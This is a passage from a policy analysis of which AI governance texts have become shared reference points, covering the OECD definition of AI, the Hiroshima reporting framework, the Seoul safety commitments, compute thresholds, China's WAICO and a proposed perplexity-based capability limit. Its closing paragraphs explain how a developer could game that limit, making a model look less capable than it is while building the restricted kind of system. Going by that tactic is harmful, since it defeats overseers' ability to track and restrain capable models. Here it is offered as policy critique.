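If each of the seven G7 countries sent its own four-hour questionnaire to the 35 organisations that have used version 2.0, the organisations would spend 980 hours filling in 245 questionnaires. With one shared questionnaire, they would spend 140 hours. The OECD estimates that the form takes up to four hours, depending on whether the information is already to hand. A large company that needs approval from several departments may well take longer, in which case a shared form would save it even more time.

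The calculation assumes that the seven governments would otherwise have sent their own questionnaires and would accept the shared answers instead. Little evidence supports either assumption. The OECD warns participants that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework. Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments consider the reports in procurement and funding decisions, and that policymakers explain how they use the answers, which suggests that neither was common practice in January 2026.

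The best evidence about duplication comes from a French research centre, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, which compared version 2.0 with the EU's binding AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies it. OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80 per cent of the questions touch on EU requirements and that 58 per cent of those show strong or partial alignment, which is about 46 per cent of all the questions. A company that has gathered evidence for European regulators can therefore reuse some of it for the OECD. But it still has to satisfy the regulators, so the overlap makes an additional report easier to produce without removing an existing one.

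Companies may gain more from preparing a report than from publishing it. Many of those interviewed in 2025 thought that bringing departments together and agreeing on terms had been as valuable as the report itself. Business customers may also save time if a supplier has already answered their basic questions. These benefits go to companies and their customers. Governments would save on monitoring only if they used the reports in place of enquiries they would otherwise have made.

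Critics of voluntary promises think that making reporting easier does not address the main problem. In a statement to the 2025 G7 summit, CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability but argued that voluntary commitments could not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It urged governments to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. G7 ministers made a more modest request that December, asking the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. This was an admission that the reports still took too much effort to read, however much work the form had saved the companies.

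The framework's defenders reasonably argue that unverified reports still have value. A public statement gives employees, customers and journalists something specific to test, and a company may be more careful with a claim that it has attested to and must renew each year. CSIS adds that the underlying code could become a reference in private contracts and might influence decisions about legal liability. These pressures work best on precise claims, but the form lets a company decide how precise to be.

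### Checking the summit promises

Nobody has to report on a summit promise, and there is no common reporting form or shared staff to collect the answers. In *Building Momentum*, published a week after the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the non-profit Partnership on AI undertook to fill part of this gap by tracking progress on past and future summit commitments. The organisation, which works with companies, academics and civil society groups, wanted to state clearly what participants had agreed at each of the four summits and how far they had carried it out. The announcement did not explain how it would judge whether a promise had been kept, or whether the companies concerned would have to provide evidence.

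Staff from Microsoft and Google DeepMind spoke at the organisation's event in New Delhi. Good relations with companies could help a tracker obtain information but could also make it reluctant to publish an unfavourable verdict. A clear method would help readers judge which had happened.

Some promises need hardly any tracking. Anyone can check public records and confirm in a few minutes that governments missed their Paris deadline for risk thresholds, so a tracker would do little more than remind people of it.

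The companies' promises at Seoul are harder to check. A tracker can easily record whether each of the 16 companies published a plan for managing severe risks, but judging whether the plan is adequate takes expertise, and checking whether the company follows it takes access to internal records. A tracker that counted only published plans could give every company full marks while missing a serious breach.

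In the Hiroshima reports, developers of the most capable models described thresholds and safeguards much like those in the Seoul commitments, which makes the commitments a little easier to check. But the two groups of companies do not match. Of the Seoul signatories named earlier, Microsoft, Anthropic and apparently Google have reported under both versions of the framework, Amazon has reported only under the first, and Samsung has not reported at all. Even for companies in both groups, a reader would be checking one voluntary statement against another.

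A tracker also needs a promise definite enough to break, which rules out most of the New Delhi Declaration.

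## Which AI texts have become reference points

A text counts as focal if users who did not write it chose it over alternatives, partly because they expected others to choose it too. Four candidates have spread widely enough to test: the OECD's definition and principles, the Hiroshima code, the safety commitments that companies made at Seoul, and two figures for the computing power used to train a model. Tracing whether lawmakers have used a text is easier than tracing whether companies have kept a promise, because borrowed words appear in the law.

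### The OECD definition of an AI system

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission wrote its own definition of AI as software built with techniques listed in an annex. By March 2023 negotiators in the European Parliament had moved to wording close to the OECD's, according to Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*. Left-of-centre members had wanted a broader definition. According to the draft preamble, alignment would bring "legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance".

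The Parliament's negotiators also edited what they borrowed, and the OECD later made some of the same edits.

| Text | Objectives | Outputs | Environments | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "Real or virtual" | "Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Parliament draft, March 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2019 | "Physical or virtual" | As OECD 2019 |
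| OECD, November 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Adds "content" | "Physical or virtual" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 | Keeps the 2019 phrase and adds that systems may adapt |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |

OECD experts may already have been discussing "explicit or implicit" objectives in early 2023, so the table doesn't show who copied whom. But the OECD openly wanted its definition to match others. Its member governments updated the definition urgently, before finishing their wider review of the principles. *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained* describes this as a timely occasion to align with rules then in preparation, including in the EU and Japan. The OECD's governing council adopted the new wording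 on 8 November 2023, and EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act a month later.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note to member governments, explains that negotiators changed the AI Act's definition to bring it closer to the work of international organisations, "notably the OECD". The final preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 12*, gives "international convergence" as one of the aims. The two definitions still differ, because the AI Act keeps the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had dropped because readers might take it to describe a single system whose autonomy changes over time.

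The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, followed the OECD more closely in its 2024 convention on AI. The drafters gave two reasons for using the OECD's definition in their explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). They thought the OECD and its experts had done high-quality work, and they wanted governments to harmonise their terms and so apply different instruments consistently in national law. We would expect the second reason if the definition were focal. The drafters also drew on recent OECD work for their list of the stages in an AI system's life, from planning to retirement.

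The groups that wrote these texts overlapped a good deal. The EU takes part in the OECD's work. Twenty-seven Council of Europe members also belong to the OECD, as do seven of the 11 states outside the Council that joined its negotiations. OECD representatives also attended. Some delegations were therefore choosing a definition that their own governments had approved a few months earlier.

American state legislatures are a better test because they have no seat at the OECD. Colorado's AI law of May 2024 covers machine-based systems that, for an explicit or implicit objective, infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. California adopted similar wording in September 2024 as a common definition for several of its laws. The states' motives are harder to establish than the EU's, but a state regulating companies that operate worldwide has an obvious reason to use words those companies' lawyers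 already know.

The definition has not spread everywhere. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a finding by the Center for Democracy and Technology that executive orders on AI in about 13 American states do not define the term consistently. Congress also put most of the OECD's 2019 wording into a federal law that took effect in 2021, before the OECD revised it. The statute does not change when the OECD updates its text, so both versions can remain in use.

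Even so, the OECD definition comes closest of the four candidates to being focal. The EU dropped its own draft in favour of it, and both European bodies said they chose it partly to match others. It gained this status partly because both sides adjusted. Unlike the river in Schelling's example, which is fixed, the OECD's text was revised towards the definition European lawmakers were moving to.

### The OECD principles and the G20

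The principles reached China through the G20, but the definition did not. G20 (2019) ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 June 2019, 17 days after the OECD adopted its Recommendation. They attached to their statement a set of "G20 AI Principles" that closely follows the OECD's but leaves out the definitions. The G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note" of the recommendations to governments. The Japan Times (2019) observed when the meeting opened that China and Russia had not signed the OECD version.

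A ready-made text probably saved the G20 a long negotiation. But Japan, an OECD member, chaired the meeting and the OECD attended, so this was hardly a case of outsiders choosing the text independently. The ministers also described the principles as non-binding. Under one principle, those who develop and operate AI should respect "democratic values". The Chinese government accepted that phrase, so its endorsement is poor evidence that it intended to apply the principles as other signatories understood them.

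The following year, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, ministers also supported the recommendations to governments and attached examples of national policies, according to Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. They promised to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", which left each government to decide what that required.

The principles are hard to trace any further because many other texts contain similar ones. ITU reports that almost all countries and organisations now endorse fairness, transparency and accountability in some form, though participants in its discussions thought these would remain aspirational without practical tools. A national strategy that calls for transparency might draw on the OECD, UNESCO or no specific source. The definition is easier to follow because wording as distinctive as "infers, from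 the input it receives" is unlikely to appear in another text unless it was copied.

A government that works from the G20's copy, the 2019 annex, is also using wording that the OECD has since replaced. The annex places risk management under robustness and safety, whereas the OECD moved it to accountability in 2024 and added a passage on misinformation.

### The Hiroshima code

The clearest official use of the Hiroshima texts is in Japan. According to CSIS (2024), the government wrote the Hiroshima guiding principles into its AI Guidelines for Business, a voluntary guide for companies. Japan chaired the G7 while the principles were being drafted, so the government was using its own work. Another Japanese text, the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), gives organisations steps and worksheets for reporting on their AI governance.

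For other G7 members, CSIS mostly described what might happen. It thought Canada could build the code into its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and that the American executive order on AI left room for it. Faveri and colleagues record that the Canadian bill later died when Parliament was prorogued, and that the Trump administration revoked the executive order in January 2025.

The Hiroshima code had a better chance of being taken up in the EU. The AI Act requires the Commission's AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps develop codes of practice, and CSIS hoped that those codes would incorporate or cite the Hiroshima code. The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers many of the same topics, including risk assessment, security and incident reporting. The French comparison of the OECD's questionnaire with EU requirements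 also found substantial overlap.

But overlap is weak evidence of borrowing here. The EU takes part in the G7, and the Commission worked on both the Hiroshima texts and the AI Act. CSIS found that the Hiroshima code built on policies that already existed across the G7, so two documents that both recommend red-teaming and security controls may share older sources. A distinctive Hiroshima phrase or test in the EU code would be stronger evidence, but the Hiroshima code contains few. CSIS judged that it "lacks specificity to serve as useful material guidance".

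The Council of Europe's drafters named the Hiroshima principles and code among seven sets of instruments they took into account, and they listed the Bletchley Declaration among three political statements that had inspired the talks. They knew these texts but turned to the OECD when they needed an exact definition.

The Hiroshima code has become a reference point for Japanese guidance and for the OECD's reporting framework, both of which its sponsors control. There is little evidence that lawmakers elsewhere have treated it as the text everyone else would use.

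### The Seoul commitments

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out when a model's risks would become intolerable and what they would do to keep risks below that level. Similar duties later appeared in the EU's code of practice and in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025.

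| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | California SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies that signed | Companies that sign in order to show compliance with the AI Act | Large developers of models above a compute threshold |
| Risk thresholds | Company sets the point at which severe risks become intolerable | Company defines risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk | Company describes thresholds for potentially catastrophic capabilities |
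| When safeguards are inadequate | Do not develop or deploy the model | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Follow the company's own framework |
| Publication | Public, with exceptions for sensitive information | Framework goes to the AI Office; companies publish a summary where necessary | Public, with permitted redactions |

All three leave it to the company to write the framework and set thresholds. A legislature could instead have fixed the thresholds itself or required a licence, so the resemblance is more informative than a shared commitment to transparency would be.

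The idea predates the Seoul summit, though. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the summit began. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was uneven. They could have learned this from the companies without reading the Seoul text. The summit added a common description of the practice and signatures from companies that had not yet published a framework.

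Some of the same people were also involved. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, was one of the chairs of the EU code's work on safety. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair, had helped the British government organise the Bletchley summit. Because they had taken part in the earlier discussions, they did not need to guess which ideas others would recognise. Their involvement may explain the similarity better than any convergence in what governments expected.

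New York's RAISE Act is stronger evidence of a wish to match another text, but that text was a California law, SB 53. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators then agreed to give up part of that version to bring the act closer to SB 53. She signed the amended act in December and presented it as a common benchmark for the two states.

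The Seoul text may still have contributed indirectly to later legislation. If sixteen companies had not accepted the same general duty, legislators might have found it harder to argue that the duty was practicable. But later drafters took the idea from Seoul or from the companies and wrote their own clauses. A safety framework with thresholds is now a familiar kind of rule, but the Seoul wording has not become standard.

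### Two numbers that no forum chose

Regulators who want rules for only the most capable models need a way to identify them. CSIS pointed out in 2024 that the Hiroshima code did not define "advanced" AI and that governments had no agreed criterion, such as the number of calculations used in training or the size of the dataset. The Seoul ministers planned thresholds for severe risk, not for identifying advanced models, but never delivered them, and governments set their own numbers instead.

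The American executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU chose a threshold of 10^25 that December. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and about 290 days to reach 10^26.

The EU's figure of 10^25 was a compromise. According to the Council of the European Union, member governments had wanted 10^26 and the Parliament something lower than 10^25. The Council may have taken 10^26 from the American order, since it revised its negotiating mandate only a month later, but it does not give a source for the number in its account of the compromise. At the time, outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, at around 2 × 10^25, and no known model had reached 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 therefore covered existing models, while 10^26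 covered only future ones.

Both numbers are round, which helps them stand out. A foreign legislature would be unlikely to settle on 3.7 × 10^25, for example. But every power of ten is equally round, so roundness could narrow the choice without deciding it, and the United States and the EU ended up with thresholds a factor of ten apart. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which put it over the European threshold and well under the American one.

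Within the United States, 10^26 looks like a focal point. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used it, as did SB 53 and the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both Californian bills, which explains some of the continuity, but New York's bill had different sponsors. The executive order was no longer in force by 2025, so legislators that year did not choose 10^26 to fit a federal requirement. They had little technical reason to prefer it to, say, 5 × 10^25, but companies and other legislators already recognised it, so using it avoided an argument over which number to choose.

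This suggests that focal points in AI policy can emerge without an international forum. A powerful government acting alone moved first, much as Krasner would have predicted, and its number remained in use after the order that contained it had ended. The weakness of such a number is that nobody is responsible for revising it for everyone. The Commission must adapt the EU's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but that would not change California's. The OECD, by contrast, can revise its definition in one place, though legislatures may be slow to adopt the change.

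### Anchors and hooks

Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, published jointly with Microsoft as a draft for comment, calls an instrument an "anchor" if it provides foundational context for other efforts, and a "hook" if it builds from an anchor into another subject or level of detail. For example, an industry standard that spells out how to meet a transparency principle would be a hook on that principle.

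The draft places these links on a map with two axes. One runs from broad declarations down to technical standards. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) report in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* that the number of layers on this axis grew from eight to 15 between 2020 and 2025. The other axis lists subjects such as safety and accountability, taken partly from the OECD principles, so the map itself puts the OECD's text to practical use. The same instrument can be both an anchor and a hook. The Hiroshima reporting framework is an anchor for tools that identify and manage risks, and a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act.

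Officials and experts who discussed the draft at a Brookings dialogue in April 2026 saw the OECD principles and definition as among the closest things to a universal anchor, which fits the record of other texts copying them. They also warned against "anchor inflation", where people call so many instruments foundational that the label stops helping anyone decide where to start. This warning is consistent with Gneezy and Rottenstreich's finding that prominent rivals make it harder to settle on one option.

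An anchor is not necessarily a focal point. Partnership on AI accepts that different actors may treat different instruments as anchors, and argues that the system can stay coherent if the instruments connect well. That may be enough for a company navigating the rules, but it does not help two governments that need to pick the same reporting form, because each could sensibly choose a different anchor. In the discussion guide for the Brookings dialogue, participants were asked to name three instruments that do or should act as anchors. Identifying the focal points would require asking them which three everyone else would name. In laboratory experiments, these two kinds of question produced quite different answers.

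The framework also risks rewarding sponsors for promoting their own texts, since any forum can easily call its text an anchor and has a reason to do so. A sceptical reader could check how many texts not written by the sponsors draw on each supposed anchor. Several draw on the OECD definition, including the laws of Colorado and California, but few draw on the Hiroshima code.

### Shared words and separate duties

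Faveri and colleagues define regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, for example when several countries build the same standard into their regulations. They see a dilemma for anyone writing a new rule, since copying an existing one keeps regulation simple but entrenches its flaws, while a new text may be better but adds to the confusion. The OECD and the EU partly escaped this dilemma by editing the same definition of AI in turn, though their agreement covered only what counts as AI.

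A company that sells software for screening job applicants illustrates how far this goes. If the software learned from past hiring decisions, it will probably count as an AI system under the EU, Council of Europe and Colorado texts, so the company's lawyers can largely reuse one analysis. Their next question is what the company must do, and there the answers diverge:

- The EU AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and requires documentation and monitoring, among other things.
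- The Council of Europe convention leaves each government to choose its measures for private companies, and these may be voluntary.
- Colorado's law, as adopted in 2024, required reasonable care to avoid discrimination.
- The G20 principles impose no duty at all.

New York City passed a law on automated tools for employment decisions in 2021 without waiting for a common definition of AI. The law requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses such a tool. This requirement is more precise than anything in the OECD principles, though the law draws little on the work of the international forums.

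Duties can also change while the shared words stay the same. In 2026 the EU passed an amending regulation that deferred the dates for its high-risk rules, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out. The definition stayed the same, but companies got more time before some of its most demanding consequences took effect.

Two courts could apply the same definition to the same program and disagree about whether it is AI. Both European texts exclude simpler software that only executes rules written by people, which rules out a basic tax calculator but not an image classifier trained on data. Expert systems, which reason from knowledge that specialists have encoded, are harder to classify. The AI Act's preamble treats inference from encoded knowledge as a characteristic of AI, so many of these systems should count, but someone has to decide where executing rules ends and inference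 begins. The Council of Europe also allowed governments to specify the definition further in national law.

The common definition is still useful. It removes one source of the conflicts that Keohane expected in a dense policy area, and it lets officials compare their rules without first arguing about how to define the subject. It also saves organisations some of the work of reconciling terms. Participants at the Brookings dialogue complained that this work takes effort away from improving practices, and some thought the burden falls hardest on small organisations and public bodies.

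One participant distinguished interoperability from compatibility. Technical systems and vocabularies can be interoperable, meaning that people or machines can exchange information and understand it in the same way. Laws more often need to be compatible, so that a company can obey two countries' laws at once while each government keeps its own policy. The participant worried that people who confuse the two concepts will present a contested political choice as a technical necessity. The gap between the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations is a small example. Governments could fairly easily adopt a common method for counting operations, but a common threshold would require them to agree on which companies to regulate.

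The dialogue's suggestion was to publish maps between frameworks such as the Hiroshima code, the American standards agency's voluntary risk framework and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001. A company could then see how far complying with one satisfies the others. Such a map can make the texts easier to compare even where they differ but, as with the OECD's questionnaire, it removes duplicate work only if regulators accept each other's paperwork.

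## Rival reference points and bargains made outside the forums

The OECD's definition of AI spread among governments that belong to the OECD or the Council of Europe, and among American states that regulate the same companies. China belongs to neither organisation, but any serious agreement on the most capable models would need China's participation. Tanner and colleagues report a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. A text that only one side treats as a reference point cannot serve as a focal point between them, because Schelling's river worked by standing out to both commanders.

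### An organisation in Shanghai

Since July 2026 China has also had an organisation where it can develop its own reference texts. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and published a 13-point plan for global AI governance alongside the proposal. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to promote cooperation on AI and steer its development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

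Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that five more countries, Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam, signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization on 31 July. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a Chinese spokesman said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He also said the organisation was still being set up.

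The WAICO agreement provides for a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council may admit observers and create working groups. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, reports these details in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* and lists three priorities for WAICO: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need AI products with those that supply them, and supporting the UN's work on AI.

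None of these priorities requires a rival rulebook. But the RCC, a regional body of post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards and making AI products work together among WAICO's main functions (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). Those are coordination problems, so a shared text could help with them.

The Shanghai conference also produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on the ethical governance of AI, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Both are possible reference points for WAICO's members, though they are too new to have users.

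Participants in a Brookings dialogue a week after the signing described WAICO as more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. SESEC lists ten African countries among the 29 original signatories, including Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa, contrary to the participants' remark that few African countries had taken part.

### Who may join, and for what purpose

The month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned organisation with 14 other AI institutions and texts. They wanted to know whether it would fill a gap. Using public documents, they recorded how each one admits members and rated how much weight it gives to various principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the ratings into an index:

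orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive one that it leans towards sovereignty and development. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state. These are nine of the 15 results:

| Institution or text | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
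| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all states | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Open to all states | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Open to all states | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all states | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Seoul summit | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| OECD principles | Depends on capability | −1.0 | 0.50 |
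| Hiroshima Process | Depends on shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no established international body combines universal membership, no test of political values and an agenda centred on development. The only other case they place with WAICO in this category is China's 2023 initiative, a declaration that WAICO is meant to turn into an organisation. They found that none of the eight Western-led cases centres its agenda on development, while six of the other seven do.

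The index leans positive. It has three positive terms and two negative ones, so a text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, not 0. UNESCO's recommendation also scores +1. The claim that the corner is empty therefore depends on drawing a line somewhere between +1 and +1.5, and a half-point change in one rating could give UNESCO's recommendation the same score as China's initiative. Nobody had independently repeated the coding to check the ratings.

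The link between entry rules and orientation also deserves some caution. A body that admits only states committed to human rights will naturally write about human rights, so the two measures overlap. Guey and colleagues had to rate WAICO from speeches and plans, which tend to be broader than the negotiated texts they used for many of the other bodies. They acknowledge this limitation and the small sample. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but they published their ratings and data so others can dispute them.

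They also made three predictions that can now be checked against the membership list. They expected WAICO to attract mainly developing countries missing from Western-led bodies, and none of the 37 members that SESEC lists belongs to the OECD. They expected no political condition on entry, and WAICO presents itself as open to any state. They expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, and only three countries on SESEC's list (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) also belong to it.

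The study's broad findings are better supported than its exact scores. WAICO does bring together governments that the OECD and G7 mostly leave out, but it is still unclear what it will ask them to agree on.

### Whether two sets of texts get in the way

If ten countries must each choose between two reporting templates and all choose the same one, all 45 pairs of countries match. If they split into two groups of five, only 20 pairs match, slightly fewer than the average of 22.5 if every country tossed a coin. But these matches are not random, and if the countries in each group trade mostly with one another, two templates may serve them nearly as well as one. Companies that sell to both groups would then have the trouble of using both templates.

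By this reasoning, having two sets of texts does little harm where each group can settle matters internally. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) goes further and argues that countries do not need identical rules to cooperate. The study covers 327 documents issued between 2015 and 2024 by APEC, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and the G20. A language model did the first round of coding, and the researchers then checked quotations and developed the themes by hand.

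All four organisations prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work and climate policy, but chose different tools. To reduce bias in algorithms, for example, APEC favours regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, while the African Union wants datasets that represent African cultures. Turobov and colleagues call such arrangements functionally equivalent, meaning that different rules can serve the same purpose.

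Official documents can show that governments share a goal, but not that a sandbox and a better dataset reduce bias by the same amount. The argument also works better for goals that countries can pursue separately and in different ways, such as reducing bias, than for a shared system for reporting AI accidents, which requires them to agree on what counts as an accident.

Some governments have joined initiatives on both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Indonesia and Kenya belong to both WAICO and the Hiroshima Friends Group. Turobov and colleagues describe ASEAN as deliberately working with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once so that no single power dominates. Governments like these have a reason to keep the two sets of texts compatible, because a conflict between them would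 hurt these governments. They also have little reason to reject either set, so their signatures are weak evidence of which text they would use.

Experts disagree about whether WAICO is trying to write rival rules. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that institutions shape accepted practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks. In his view, WAICO would not have to replace other forums, because its members could grow used to China's approach within WAICO and then promote it at the UN. Veronika Blablová, a CEIAS researcher, thinks WAICO mostly brings projects China was already running with individual countries into a formal organization. Guey and colleagues, who call WAICO "a caucus with an address", are closer to her view.

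If Blablová is right, Chinese norms may spread mainly through software. Chinese companies release many capable models that anyone may download and adapt, and a ministry that builds its services on one of them may adopt its safety settings and documentation without reading an action plan. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly links Beijing's ambition to set rules to the progress of its models. Market share would then establish the standard, which is closer to Krasner's account of power than to Schelling's river. That standard might not be very firm, however, since a government that can modify a model can also change its safety settings.

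A damaging split is most likely in technical standards, where a near match is often useless. Speakers at the Brookings dialogue thought that the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents. Several also worried that WAICO and Pax Silica together would encourage everyone to see AI governance as a contest between two powers. A government that expected such a contest might choose a standard because of which power sponsored it, even if the other standard suited its companies better.

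### What Trump and Xi agreed about control

The United States and China have begun to bargain directly. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account included a call to keep AI "always under human control".

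US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite agreement, under which humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

If the forums' texts guide later bargains, some of their wording or ideas should turn up here. China's phrase, however, comes from earlier Chinese documents. Ethical norms issued by a government-appointed expert committee in 2021 required that AI always remain under human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the demand in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, calling on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The phrase is therefore poor evidence of a focal point, because in Shenzhen China was repeating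 a position it had held for years.

The idea Bessent described came through nuclear diplomacy. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House published that wording, and China's account of the meeting included the same point.

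The hosts of the AI summits had kept military AI off the agenda, so the two presidents could hardly have drawn these words from the summits when they took up the subject.

The Lima sentence covers one decision, made by very few people, and each government could say fairly precisely what obeying it would involve. The formula attributed to the Shenzhen talks is much broader. "Human control" of military AI might mean that an officer approves every strike, that somebody can switch the system off, or only that a commander sets its limits beforehand. Washington and Beijing could both endorse the phrase while keeping quite different weapons. As a focal point, it would have the same defect as most summit declarations, because each side would know that the other had accepted the words but could not infer what it would do.

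"Guardrails" is no more precise. In 2021, Biden spoke to Xi about "common-sense guardrails" to keep competition from turning into conflict, so the word was already familiar from diplomacy that had little to do with AI.

Even the dialogue had a bilateral precedent. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI, and their representatives met in Geneva in May 2024. The agreement came two weeks after both countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so the Bletchley summit may have helped prepare it. But the presidents were due to meet anyway, and both had reasons to discuss AI regardless of the summit.

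### A limit measured in perplexity

About two weeks after the Shenzhen talks, AI companies began a separate argument over numerical limits on AI. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

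Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model reads a passage one word at a time and gives the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity, and a model would need further safeguards to go below it.

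Such a number is attractive as a focal point because it comes from a standard formula, laboratories already calculate it, and outsiders can track it once a company publishes its figures. OpenAI released its record on 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The evaluation group METR then used these data to calculate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the underlying measure of prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

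Comparing two companies' models is harder because models divide text into pieces of different sizes. If two models each give a whole passage a probability of 2^−100, they have predicted it equally well, but a model that splits the passage into 50 pieces has a perplexity of 4, while one that splits it into 25 has a perplexity of 16. Measuring per character removes this discrepancy. The laboratories would still need a common test passage that none of them had used in training, and OpenAI's published record was based on its own code.

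Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the same measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success.

A company trying to game a limit would want its model to look less capable than it is, whereas most tests are gamed by making a model look better. It could do this by cutting back the stage of training in which models learn to predict text and shifting effort to reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments with little change in its perplexity. The company would then stay within the limit while building the kind of system the limit was meant to restrict.

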